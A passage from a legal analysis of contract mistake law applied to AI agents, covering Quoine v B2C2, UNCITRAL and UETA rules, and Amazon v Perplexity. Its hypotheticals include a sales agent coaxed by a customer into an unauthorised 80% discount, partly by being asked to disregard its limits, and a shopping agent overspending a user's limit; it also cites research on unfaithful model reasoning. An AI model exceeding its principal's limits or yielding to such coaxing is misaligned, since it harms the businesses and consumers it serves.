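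Under the American rule, Paddy Power could have argued that Durber, like Donovan, would receive an undeserved windfall. But gamblers pay for the chance of a windfall. The company had also left the altered display untested for 48 days, so a court could reasonably assign the risk of the mistake to the company.

### Cases A and B

In Case A, a furniture retailer's AI agent offers 15% off despite an instruction to stop at 10%. In Case B, a customer spends an hour coaxing it into offering 80% off. The table below compares these prices, and a 40% discount, with the prices in the four sales cases. For the furniture, the intended price is the lowest price the retailer meant to accept.

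| Sale | Stated price | Intended price | Stated as a share of intended | Why the seller escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printers, Singapore | S$66 | S$3,854 | 1.7% | Buyers knew |
| Laptop, Germany | €245 | €2,650 | 9% | Seller did not intend the price |
| Case B, 80% off | $2,000 | $9,000 | 22% | Hypothetical |
| Hare skins, England | Price per pound | Price per piece | About a third | Buyer knew |
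| 40% off | $6,000 | $9,000 | 67% | Hypothetical |
| Jaguar, California | $25,995 | $37,995 | 68% | Result unconscionable |
| Case A, 15% off | $8,500 | $9,000 | 94% | Hypothetical |

Suppose first that all three discounts count as mistakes. The retailer would still probably lose Case A in an American court. The error is only 5.6% of the intended price. That does not by itself rule out release, because a California court once released a building contractor whose bid was about 7% too low. But the retailer may well still make a profit at $8,500, and the discount was ordinary and gave the customer no reason for suspicion. An English court would also hold the retailer to the price, because the customer did not know of the error.

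The retailer has a much better argument in Case B, where the price is $7,000 below its minimum. An hour of haggling does not prove that the customer knew something was wrong, since people are entitled to bargain hard. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that an opportunistic buyer does not necessarily know of a mistake. A court would look for other evidence, such as whether the customer told a friend that the chatbot was broken, ordered ten sofas to resell, or hurried to pay before anyone at the retailer woke up. A transcript showing that the customer asked the AI agent to disregard its limits may be enough on its own.

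The 40% discount misses the intended price by almost the same percentage as the Jaguar's advertised price did, but the retailer cannot assume that it would win as the car dealer did. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and hoped to make about $3,000, so a 32% error guaranteed a large loss. If the furniture cost the retailer $5,000, the retailer would still make $1,000 at the discounted price, and a court would be unlikely to call that unconscionable. The case would then depend on what the customer believed. A customer who thought the offer was genuine could keep the furniture, but one who seriously suspected an error and hurried to order anyway would resemble the fourth printer buyer.

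### Why a bargained discount is harder to call a mistake

A clerical error, such as a misplaced decimal point, produces a price that nobody chose. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp*, the court repeated a distinction from an earlier case between clerical errors and errors of judgment. Holding a party to a clerical error makes it perform an agreement it never intended to make, whereas a party that made an error of judgment did intend the agreement. A discount that an AI agent gives in response to a customer's arguments looks more like an error of judgment. But the retailer never intended to give 15% and can prove it with its written instruction, much as the German seller could point to the €2,650 its employee had typed.

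The better comparison may depend on why the AI agent exceeded its limit. If a bug deleted the instruction setting the limit before the conversation began, or the agent miscalculated 10% of $10,000 as $1,500, the error is close to a clerical one. If the agent had the instruction but the customer persuaded it to exceed the limit, the error is less like a clerical one because nothing altered the figure before it reached the customer.

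It is also hard to identify what the retailer was mistaken about. Its belief that its AI agent would not offer more than 10% was largely a prediction about the agent's behaviour, whereas the Jaguar dealer was wrong about words already in print. The retailer could reply that it, too, did not know what offer the customer was accepting. But if such ignorance counted as a mistake, a shop could plead mistake whenever a clerk gave a discount that exceeded private instructions, and apparent authority would protect customers much less.

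The customer can also argue under section 154 that a deployer that knows AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and lets one conclude sales without any check, has treated its limited knowledge as sufficient. The Jaguar case weakens this argument, because the dealer must have known that newspapers make misprints and the court still did not assign it the risk. However, the court stressed that the error was isolated, that staff regularly reviewed proofs, and that no consumer can expect every price in countless advertisements to be right. A customer who negotiates a single price with the seller's own AI agent can reasonably expect greater accuracy. The retailer's position would be even worse if its records showed that the agent had exceeded the limit dozens of times before and nobody had fixed the problem.

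Bargaining also makes it harder to prove that the customer knew about the error. The S$66 price for the printer came with no explanation, but an AI agent that offers 40% off may say that the retailer is clearing old stock or rewarding a large order. A customer with no reason to doubt that explanation has less reason to suspect an error, even if the AI agent invented it. In Case B, however, the customer may have supplied the reasons for the discount, and would then know that they did not come from the retailer.

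## Whose knowledge counts when machines deal with each other?

When two conventional programs make a contract, Singapore's highest court looks at what the people who wrote or ran the programs knew. No court appears to have decided whose knowledge counts when the programs are AI agents. Under English and Singapore law, a pricing error usually releases the mistaken party from the contract only if the other side knew of it, though Singapore courts can also grant relief if the other side should have known and behaved badly. An AI agent may place an order overnight, when everyone who might have noticed the error is asleep.

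The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Four judges upheld cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The fifth, Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let the exchange cancel them.

### How a password change led to the trades

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also a market-maker there, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the exchange's market-making. A program called the Quoter set Quoine's orders using prices from other exchanges.

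On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for such failures was switched off, so nobody at Quoine noticed. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the existing orders.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software designed almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without a starting price, so Boonen had programmed it to offer to sell at 10 bitcoin per ether if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

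Two of Quoine's customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from it. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software valued their positions using the few orders left and wrongly concluded that they might not be able to repay. It then bought ether for them at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12. The software did not check whether the customers could pay, and it sold some 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf when Pulsar had only about 13.5.

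At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers between the accounts.

### What each side argued

B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to users' attention.

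Quoine's main defence was mistake. It argued that its two customers believed they were buying at close to the market rate, and that Boonen had chosen the fallback price to profit from other people's errors. B2C2 replied that there was no mistake about the price and that Boonen had done nothing improper.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor that night and to ask what they would have known. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine also argued that the court should treat the programs as legal agents and attribute their "knowledge" of the price to their users.

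B2C2 won at trial and mostly won on appeal. The appeal judges reversed a finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, because they thought a customer's balance was more like a bank deposit. But Quoine had still broken its contract, so it owed damages. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, which had risen sharply in value since the trades.

### The majority: what did the programmer know?

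One of the majority's two reasons for rejecting the defence of mistake was that the mistake concerned the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. Both programs had worked as designed and had produced the prices at which the parties traded. Pulsar and Tomita were wrong only in assuming that the exchange would not fail. The majority cited an English case in which a company had settled a claim over a ship's delay after using the wrong date to calculate the sum. The settlement was binding even though the other side had noticed the error and kept quiet.

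The other reason was that B2C2 did not know of any mistake. Nobody at the company knew that the trades were happening, so the majority had to decide whose knowledge to consider, and at what time. Boonen's software was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so each price could be traced to a choice Boonen had made. The majority asked whether Boonen, when writing the program, knew or should have known that nobody would take the fallback price except by mistake, and if so, whether Boonen meant to profit from that.

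The relevant period runs until the contract is made. A person who discovers a problem after writing the program, but leaves the program running to profit from the problem, counts as knowing about it. Discoveries after the contract do not count, so the morning email did not help Quoine. The majority thought that, if anything, the email helped B2C2, because someone who had set a trap would not have reacted that way.

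The evidence about Boonen was mostly favourable. The fallback started as a very high number, and Boonen cut it to 50 bitcoin and then to 10 for legitimate reasons. Boonen knew the exchange might run out of orders, but mainly wanted to keep the software running and thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister.

Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have contemplated that kind of mistake, not its details. This answer covers programmers who set deliberate traps. But the test is very hard to satisfy, because the programmer must believe that only a mistaken person would accept the price. A programmer who expects nine out of ten sales at that price to be errors, and the tenth to be genuine, does not believe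 this.

The majority also relied on the parties' agreement to trade through software without a right to review each deal, and saw no reason to give them that right afterwards.

### Lord Mance: what would a reasonable trader have thought?

Lord Mance agreed that this was not a mistake about a term. He relied instead on equity, a more flexible body of rules under which a court can set a contract aside. He saw computers as working for people rather than ruling over them, and he would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market could have attributed the trades to anything but a fundamental error.

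Lord Mance considered the morning email the most important document in the case, though the trial judge had not mentioned it. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost at once that nothing extraordinary had happened to the price of ether. Lord Mance objected that the majority's approach ignores the circumstances of the actual trade, which courts normally use to decide whether someone knew of a mistake. In the hare skins case, for example, the usual practice in the trade revealed the error.

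Quoine's carelessness did not change his view, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He also noted that nobody had suggested cancellation would harm B2C2 or anyone else. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin before the reversal, but B2C2 did not argue that this prevented cancellation. A resale might prevent it in another case, because equity protects innocent third parties. He also questioned whether Quoine had apparent authority to bind Pulsar to sell bitcoin that Pulsar did not have, a point neither side had argued.

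Lord Mance's dissent reaches the fairer result on these facts, because B2C2 stood to gain about 3,080 bitcoin from a fault it recognised as soon as it looked. The main drawback of his approach is uncertainty, since a trader who resells or hedges overnight needs to know that the original trade will stand. This is a small problem when the price is 250 times the market rate, but a larger one at twice the market rate, where experts could disagree about whether the price was genuine.

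An American court might not have needed to choose between these tests, because American law can release a party from a contract if the result would be harsh enough, even if the other party knew nothing of the mistake. The parties would then have argued mostly about who bore the risk of the exchange's failure.

### Do these tests work for AI agents?

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Tan (2022) argues in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* that the appeal decision leaves a gap for non-deterministic systems, meaning those that keep learning after deployment, so that their response to the same input changes over time. A system whose training has ended counts as deterministic on this definition.

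AI agents built on language models do not fit fully into either group. The model usually does not learn from each conversation, but it often generates words partly at random, so the same request can produce different prices. For the majority's test, though, it matters more that nobody chose the price. Boonen picked the figure of 10 bitcoin, whereas nobody at the furniture retailer in Case A picked the unauthorised 15% discount that its AI agent offered. That would still be true if the same conversation always led to the same offer.

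An AI agent also has no single programmer. One company trains the model, another may turn it into a shopping or sales agent, and the business using it writes the instructions. The company that trained the model doesn't know tonight's price for a chair. Boonen's closest equivalent is whoever wrote the instructions about prices. The majority referred to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer, which would let a court consider what that person knew.

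The majority's test still works if, for example, a buyer tells its AI agent to search for pricing errors and order as much as possible before the sellers notice, because the buyer then has the required knowledge and purpose. But if the buyer only tells the agent to get the best price, the buyer would have no knowledge under that test, however absurd the price. Tan expects mistaken parties to find it very hard to prove actual knowledge against someone who used a non-deterministic system, and considers whether courts should recognise constructive knowledge more readily.

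The Model Law on Automated Contracting has no rule on whose knowledge counts, although its drafters considered one. UNCITRAL reports a suggestion that a user's state of mind could be determined from the design of the system and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters omitted the rule because existing legal requirements vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

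Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require a court to find a programmer. However, an AI agent can explain a price, which B2C2's software could not. A 40% discount may look like an error to someone who sees only the order record, but reasonable to someone who has read a conversation about clearing old stock. A court applying this test should therefore imagine a trader who has read the whole conversation.

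### Is an AI agent's log its user's knowledge?

Suppose a buyer's AI agent writes "this price is probably an error" in its log and then places the order. Nobody at the buyer reads the log until the seller complains. Did the buyer know about the mistake?

If an employee had written the same note, the answer would usually be yes, because companies generally know what their staff learn on the job. The *State Farm* court, for example, treated an insurer as knowing what its claims staff knew. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, proposed a practical analysis of when software knows something and when its principal can be said to know it too. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that courts routinely infer and impute intent, and that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner mental state. They think attribution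 can achieve what people want from legal personality for AI without granting that status.

An obvious objection is that nobody read the log. *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information* (Chopra, 2012) discusses an account of how Tibetan monks study, in which knowledge must be immediately accessible, not merely stored. By that standard, a log in an unopened file is not yet the manager's knowledge. But the remark was accessible to the AI agent, which generated its next step from text that included it. The buyer had delegated the whole purchase to the agent, including looking at the price.

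A more serious objection is that the log may be unreliable. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the law professor Dave Hoffman distinguishes a record of what an AI agent did from a trustworthy account of why it did it. Companies are getting good at recording an agent's instructions, authority and commitments, but Hoffman doubts that a trustworthy account of its reasons exists for most current models. He cites 2025 Anthropic research in which hints planted in a question changed a model's answers, but the model mentioned the hints in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Asking an AI agent for its reasons later is even less reliable, because it composes a new answer each time.

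This objection is weaker for mistake than for some other disputes. The seller has to prove that the buyer's side had recognised the error by the time the AI agent placed the order, not why the agent placed it. A specific remark written before the order is good evidence of that recognition, even if the remark had no effect on what the agent did next. In the phone-shopping study that Gilbert + Tobin describe, some agents paid more than the retail price even when they "knew" the true price, so an agent's odd conduct does not show that it lacked the information.

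The lack of a remark proves much less, because a model can respond to something without mentioning it. Some remarks are weak evidence too. An AI agent that writes "may be an error" beside every discounted item shows only that it is cautious. A court should ask how specific the remark was and how often the agent wrote similar ones about prices that turned out to be genuine.

With those limits, courts should treat a specific remark made before the contract as the user's knowledge. Otherwise a company could use an AI agent to do what the Singapore printer buyers could not do in person. The result is not harsh on the user, who gives up a bargain and gets their money back. The *Quoine* majority did not consider this kind of evidence. It looked back to the programmer because nobody had taken part when the contract was made, a reason that is less persuasive if the system recorded a doubt at the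 time.

However, the rule would give businesses a reason to stop their AI agents from recording doubts. Singapore law already treats a buyer who deliberately ignores something obvious as having known it, and a court could apply the same principle to a business that configured its AI agent not to record suspicious prices.

Businesses may also try to exclude this evidence by contract. Hoffman has drafted a clause that stops either side from using prompts, logs or written reasoning to interpret or vary their agreement. It lists exceptions for fraud, disputes over the AI agent's authority and some defences that the parties cannot waive, but not for mistake. A seller could still argue that it is using the log to escape the contract, not to interpret it, so a business that wants to rely on such a clause should make it cover mistake expressly.

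Another approach avoids asking what the software believed. Gilbert + Tobin describe an argument by a scholar named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. This explains simply why the contract exists, but it deals poorly with errors, because a seller who has agreed in advance to every possible price can hardly claim that one of them was a mistake.

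### Article 8: unexpected actions

Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law attributes even an unexpected action to the system's user. The optional Article 8 then stops the other party from relying on that action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system "could not reasonably have expected the action";
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

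Both conditions are necessary, so a party is not released just because the system's action was unexpected. According to the official guide, a business that uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what the system produces, and Article 8 is an exception. During drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms if they had known about it from the start. The article covers programming faults and outside interference as well as systems working as designed, but not a person's typing errors.

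Article 8 is more favourable to the mistaken party than Singapore law. The error need not concern a term of the contract, and if the other party should have known of it, the mistaken party need not also prove bad behaviour.

UNCITRAL made the article optional because many of those involved thought existing law could deal with unexpected outputs. They worried that a special rule might interfere with national contract law and established trade practices. It would also depart from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same substantive law however a contract is made. Others thought some countries would find the article useful as a supplement, so it stayed in square brackets. Countries that adopt the article can still apply the doctrine of mistake.

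The first condition could cause difficulty for AI agents. As Gilbert + Tobin put it, "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". If a court took that literally, no deployer could meet the condition. The guide suggests a narrower test, which is whether the user could reasonably have expected the particular action, given the type of transaction and the usual practice in the trade. A retailer may know that its AI agent sometimes gives an extra 5% discount but have no reason to expect one of 80%.

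The second condition leaves the disagreement in *Quoine* unresolved. The guide's test is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the other party would have known. Someone asleep while the software trades would have known nothing of the error, but someone looking at the order might have seen it immediately. Lord Mance's reading makes more sense here, because the article is about automated contracts and would rarely help anyone if it excused every party who was not watching.

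Parties can also agree to depart from Article 8, so businesses can set their own rules for abnormal prices. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Quoine's failed notice shows that a rule on abnormal prices must become part of the contract to take effect.

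### One trade under the three tests

A wholesaler's AI agent normally sells office chairs for $200 each. One night it loses access to the price list and quotes $20. A retailer's AI agent, which has instructions to restock at the best price, writes in its log that the quote is 90% below normal and probably an error. It then orders 500 chairs, its usual quantity, for $10,000 instead of $100,000. The wholesaler finds the order in the morning and cancels it before shipping anything.

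Under the majority's test, the wholesaler would probably lose, because the retailer's staff gave an ordinary instruction and knew nothing about the quote. To win, the wholesaler would need to persuade the court to count the log as the retailer's knowledge and show that the error concerned the price itself. It could argue that its AI agent, unlike the programs in *Quoine*, did not work as intended, and that the $20 quote is therefore more like the S$66 printer price.

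Under Lord Mance's test, the wholesaler would win even without the log. A reasonable buyer who saw $200 chairs on sale for $20, with no explanation, would assume something had gone wrong. The retailer has not resold any chairs or spent money because of the order.

Article 8 would probably protect the wholesaler too, if it had no reason to expect a quote like this. The log and the size of the discount would both help satisfy the second condition. The table shows how the results change with the facts.

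| Facts | Majority's test | Lord Mance's test | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Order stands unless the log counts as knowledge | Wholesaler can cancel | Retailer probably cannot rely on the quote |
| Retailer told its AI agent to exploit pricing errors | Wholesaler wins if the error concerns a term | Wholesaler can cancel | Retailer probably cannot rely on the quote |
| The price list had failed twice that month | Order stands unless the log counts as knowledge | Wholesaler can probably cancel | Retailer can probably rely on the quote |
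| Quote is $150 and the log contains no remark | Order stands | Order stands | Retailer can rely on the quote |

A quote of $100 would be harder to judge. Half-price sales are common enough that a reasonable trader might believe in one, so Lord Mance's test would probably uphold the order. But if the retailer's AI agent had still logged a remark that the price was probably an error, the log would show more suspicion than a reasonable trader would have had. A court that accepted the log as evidence would then have to decide whether the remark showed knowledge or only a guess. An order for 5,000 chairs instead of the agent's usual 500 would help the wholesaler.

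## Who bears the loss when a buyer's own agent gets it wrong?

In most of the United States, the buyer will probably bear the loss, at least at first. In Case C, a consumer tells an AI shopping agent to spend no more than $500, and it orders $5,000 of goods from an online seller who doesn't know about the limit. If the consumer linked the agent to their account with the seller, neither attribution nor apparent authority is likely to release them. They must then rely on the legal rules about errors or try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent.

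Many of these mistakes will never become legal disputes, because shops often take back goods that customers don't want. The law matters more if the seller charges for returns, or has supplied something it can no longer resell, such as a ticket for last night's concert.

### Section 10 of UETA

Section 10 of UETA applies when a change or error occurs in an electronic record sent between the parties. The drafters' comment illustrates both with a buyer who wants 100 widgets. It is a change if the buyer's computer system turns the order into one for 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 and sends the message before noticing.

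Paragraph 1 concerns security procedures. Suppose a seller and a regular customer have agreed that the seller's system will check every order against a spending limit the customer has registered with the seller. The customer's AI agent sends an order for $5,000, and the seller's system skips the check. Because the customer followed the procedure, the seller didn't, and the check would have revealed the error, the customer can avoid the order (deprive it of legal effect).

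This rule covers errors by machines as well as by people, so it is the part of section 10 most likely to help someone whose AI agent has overspent. But it applies only if the buyer and seller agreed on the procedure. In Case C, the consumer gave the limit only to the shopping agent, so there was no agreement with the seller. Setting a limit with a payment company would not create one either.

Paragraph 2 protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 in a seller's chat window, and the seller's AI agent takes the order immediately. The shopper can avoid the order if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The drafters reasoned that two people dealing with each other are more likely to catch an error before anyone acts on it, whereas an automated seller may already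 have shipped the goods.

Sellers can easily stop this right from arising. The drafters suggest a confirmation screen, or a return message that the shopper must accept before the sale is complete. Without such a step, a shopper who learns of the error can avoid the order on these conditions:

- they promptly tell the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- they take reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the seller asks;
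- they have not used it or received any benefit from it.

The condition about benefit is strict because the drafters count mere access to information as a benefit. Someone who bought a market report by mistake therefore cannot avoid the purchase by deleting the file. A buyer also loses the right to avoid the purchase if what they bought changes in value before they can return it.

Under paragraph 3, the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, determine the effect of any other change or error. Paragraph 4 prevents the parties from contracting out of paragraphs 2 and 3, so a seller's terms cannot remove the shopper's right to correct a typing error. But because paragraph 3 refers to the contract, a seller's terms can probably still make the buyer bear the risk of a shopping agent's errors, subject to the usual limits on unfair terms.

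### Can users undo their own agent's mistakes?

Some commentators think section 10 gives users much more than this. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood discuss a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that UETA lets the user reverse the purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error, and that the agent's provider cannot exclude this right in its terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives a similar account and adds that the right exists even if the user made the error.

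The uniform wording does not support this reading. The West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error*, which follows the model act, requires an error "made by the individual in dealing with" another person's electronic agent. Paragraph 2 therefore covers only the user's own errors. The drafters' comment confirms that the paragraph is limited to human error, and it classes a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under paragraph 1 or the law of mistake.

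The conditions for using the right also support the narrow reading. The individual must notify "the other person" and return what that person supplied. That person must be the seller, who supplied the mugs, so the program that should have offered a chance to correct the error is the seller's. On the broad reading, a seller could lose a sale because software it did not design, and may not have known about, lacked a confirmation step. Stern and Greenwood themselves ask whether any purchase by an AI agent would be final before the user had reviewed it, and how long the user should have to do so.

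A better argument for the broad reading starts from the attribution rule in section 9. If the shopping agent's order is the consumer's act, the agent's error is arguably the consumer's error too, made in dealing with the seller's checkout. To accept this argument, a court would have to disregard the comment that limits paragraph 2 to human error, which it could do because the comments are not binding.

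The argument would also rarely help the buyer. Most online checkouts show an order summary and ask for another click, so an AI agent that clicks past the summary has had the same opportunity as a person to correct a mistake. The argument would matter mainly when an agent sends an order straight to the seller's system with no confirmation step.

Consumers in Nevada have a somewhat stronger case. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* refers to "an error made in dealing with" another person's electronic agent, without specifying who made it. A shopping agent that misorders at an automated checkout has arguably made such an error. The consumer would still have to show that the seller's system gave no chance to correct it, and a Nevada court might interpret the section as other states do.

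The table applies paragraph 2 to a shopper who wants one mug.

| What happens | Can the shopper use paragraph 2? |
|---|---|
| Shopper types 10, and the seller's program has no confirmation step | Yes, if they meet the conditions |
| Shopper types 10, then approves a summary showing 10 | No |
| Shopper tells their own AI agent to buy 10 by mistake | Probably not, because they were not dealing with the seller's program |
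| Shopper asks for one, but their own AI agent orders 10 | No under the uniform wording, arguable in Nevada |
| Shopper types 1, but the seller's program records 10 | No, but they can argue that they never ordered 10 |

### When the buyer is the mistaken party

In Case C, then, the consumer has to use the ordinary law of mistake. Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies to buyers as well as sellers, but this consumer is in a weaker position than the car dealer in *Donovan v. RRL Corp*. The dealer would have lost more than $9,000 on one sale. If the goods in Case C are worth $5,000, the consumer has paid a fair price for things they do not want, and a court is unlikely to find that unconscionable. The seller also had no reason to know about the limit. The consumer's belief in the limit, like the retailer's in Case A, may be a prediction rather than a mistake.

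An odd order could change the result. A seller that receives an order for 100 self-heating mugs from a private address might well suspect a mistake. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, but whose AI agent books a trip to Paris, France. They ask whether the French hotel should have known about the mistake if the agent left a note with the reservation saying the guest was coming for a conference in Texas. If a receptionist read the note, the hotel had good reason to know. If only the hotel's booking software processed it, a court would have to decide whether that counts as the hotel's knowledge. The same problem arises with a buyer's log.

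The consumer must also show that they did not bear the risk. Stern and Greenwood wonder whether AI agents are so well known for departing from instructions that customers accept the risk just by using them. That conclusion would be harsh on a consumer who chose a product because its provider advertised a reliable spending limit, but fairer to one who had turned off the agent's confirmation prompts to save time.

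A seller who doesn't know that software placed the order has even less reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent identified itself, the seller would at least have a reason to ask for confirmation of an unusual purchase. One issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is whether shopping agents must identify themselves.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, both aimed mainly at hacking. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to have Comet signal when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted the signal so that it could block the Assistant.

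The federal statute applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The Ninth Circuit overturned Amazon's preliminary injunction on 4 August 2026, relying on an account of how Perplexity's Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini sets out. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

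The judges were also cautious because the same statute creates crimes. Courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes against liability, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. That concern doesn't arise in a dispute over who pays for $5,000 of goods.

The ruling decides very little about contracts. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court was only assessing Amazon's chances of success on an early record.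 An AI agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider contacts the website directly, might lead to a different result even under the same statutes.

A seller in Case C could still cite the decision to attribute the order to the consumer. But the court was describing an agent that carries out the user's directions, whereas the agent in Case C disobeyed them. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these descriptions. The comparison with Safari is least convincing when an agent buys the wrong thing, because software that fills in an address does not choose what to buy.

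The court came closest to addressing bad purchases when it considered whether Amazon would suffer harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find users the best price or product. SCC Online reports that the court expected users to blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, because they had chosen to use it. That prediction is consistent with the idea that a disappointed user should complain to the agent's provider before the seller, but it does not decide who would have to compensate the user.

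On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling had created "profound uncertainty" about when an AI agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

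Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon told people who sent Muse to shop on its site that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions its customers had agreed to.

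Those conditions could cause trouble for users. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's terms on AI agents apply to the users who deploy them, not to companies such as Perplexity. If the user, rather than Perplexity, is the one accessing the site, then the user is breaking its rules. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Few shops would want to sue their own customers, but a shop might be less generous about a mistaken order if the customer had used an AI agent that the shop's terms prohibited.

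### A European exception for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that proposes legal reforms, has drafted rules that would treat consumers more leniently. It adopted them in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), but they have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. The rules use the term "digital assistant" for an AI-driven application that helps a consumer make or manage contracts, which would include the shopping agent in Case C.

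The rules attribute a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but Article 22 makes an exception. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the condition as the assistant deviating from reasonable expectations, and describes the exception as a safeguard against malfunction or overreach. The Institute's earlier *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) took a stricter line on automated decisions in general, attributing a system's decisions to its operator.

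The Institute's summary does not specify whose expectations count, and the outcome of Case C depends on the answer. The consumer set a limit of $500 and did not expect an order for $5,000. If the test is what a consumer could reasonably expect, the consumer is not bound and the seller bears the loss. If the test is what a seller could reasonably expect, the consumer is probably bound, because a $5,000 order is normal for a shop that sells expensive goods.

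At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Her concern is strongest if the exception can apply against a seller who did nothing wrong. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, the optional rule on unexpected actions, avoids this problem by requiring that the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect the action.

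Tang also questioned whether treating assistants as tools really differs from treating them as agents. The exception supports her doubt, because people are usually responsible for what they do with a tool even when it behaves unexpectedly. A rule that releases someone when an intermediary goes further than expected looks much more like a limit on authority.

A seller who loses the sale might be able to pursue the agent's supplier instead. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers suppliers' liability to third parties. Putting the final loss on the supplier is attractive because the supplier, unlike the seller, can test the software and build in a hard spending limit. But Tang suggested that some of the liability provisions may be too burdensome for suppliers, and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official,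 warned that overly rigid obligations could hold back innovation.

Article 6 is meant to prevent unwanted purchases. Suppliers must build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely. Under a confirmation model, the consumer in Case C would see the $5,000 total before the agent could place the order. An objection model protects consumers less, because someone who misses the message may also miss the chance to stop the purchase.

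EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. The exception in Article 22 would therefore matter most for purchases outside that right, such as flights and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

### Recovering the loss from the agent's provider

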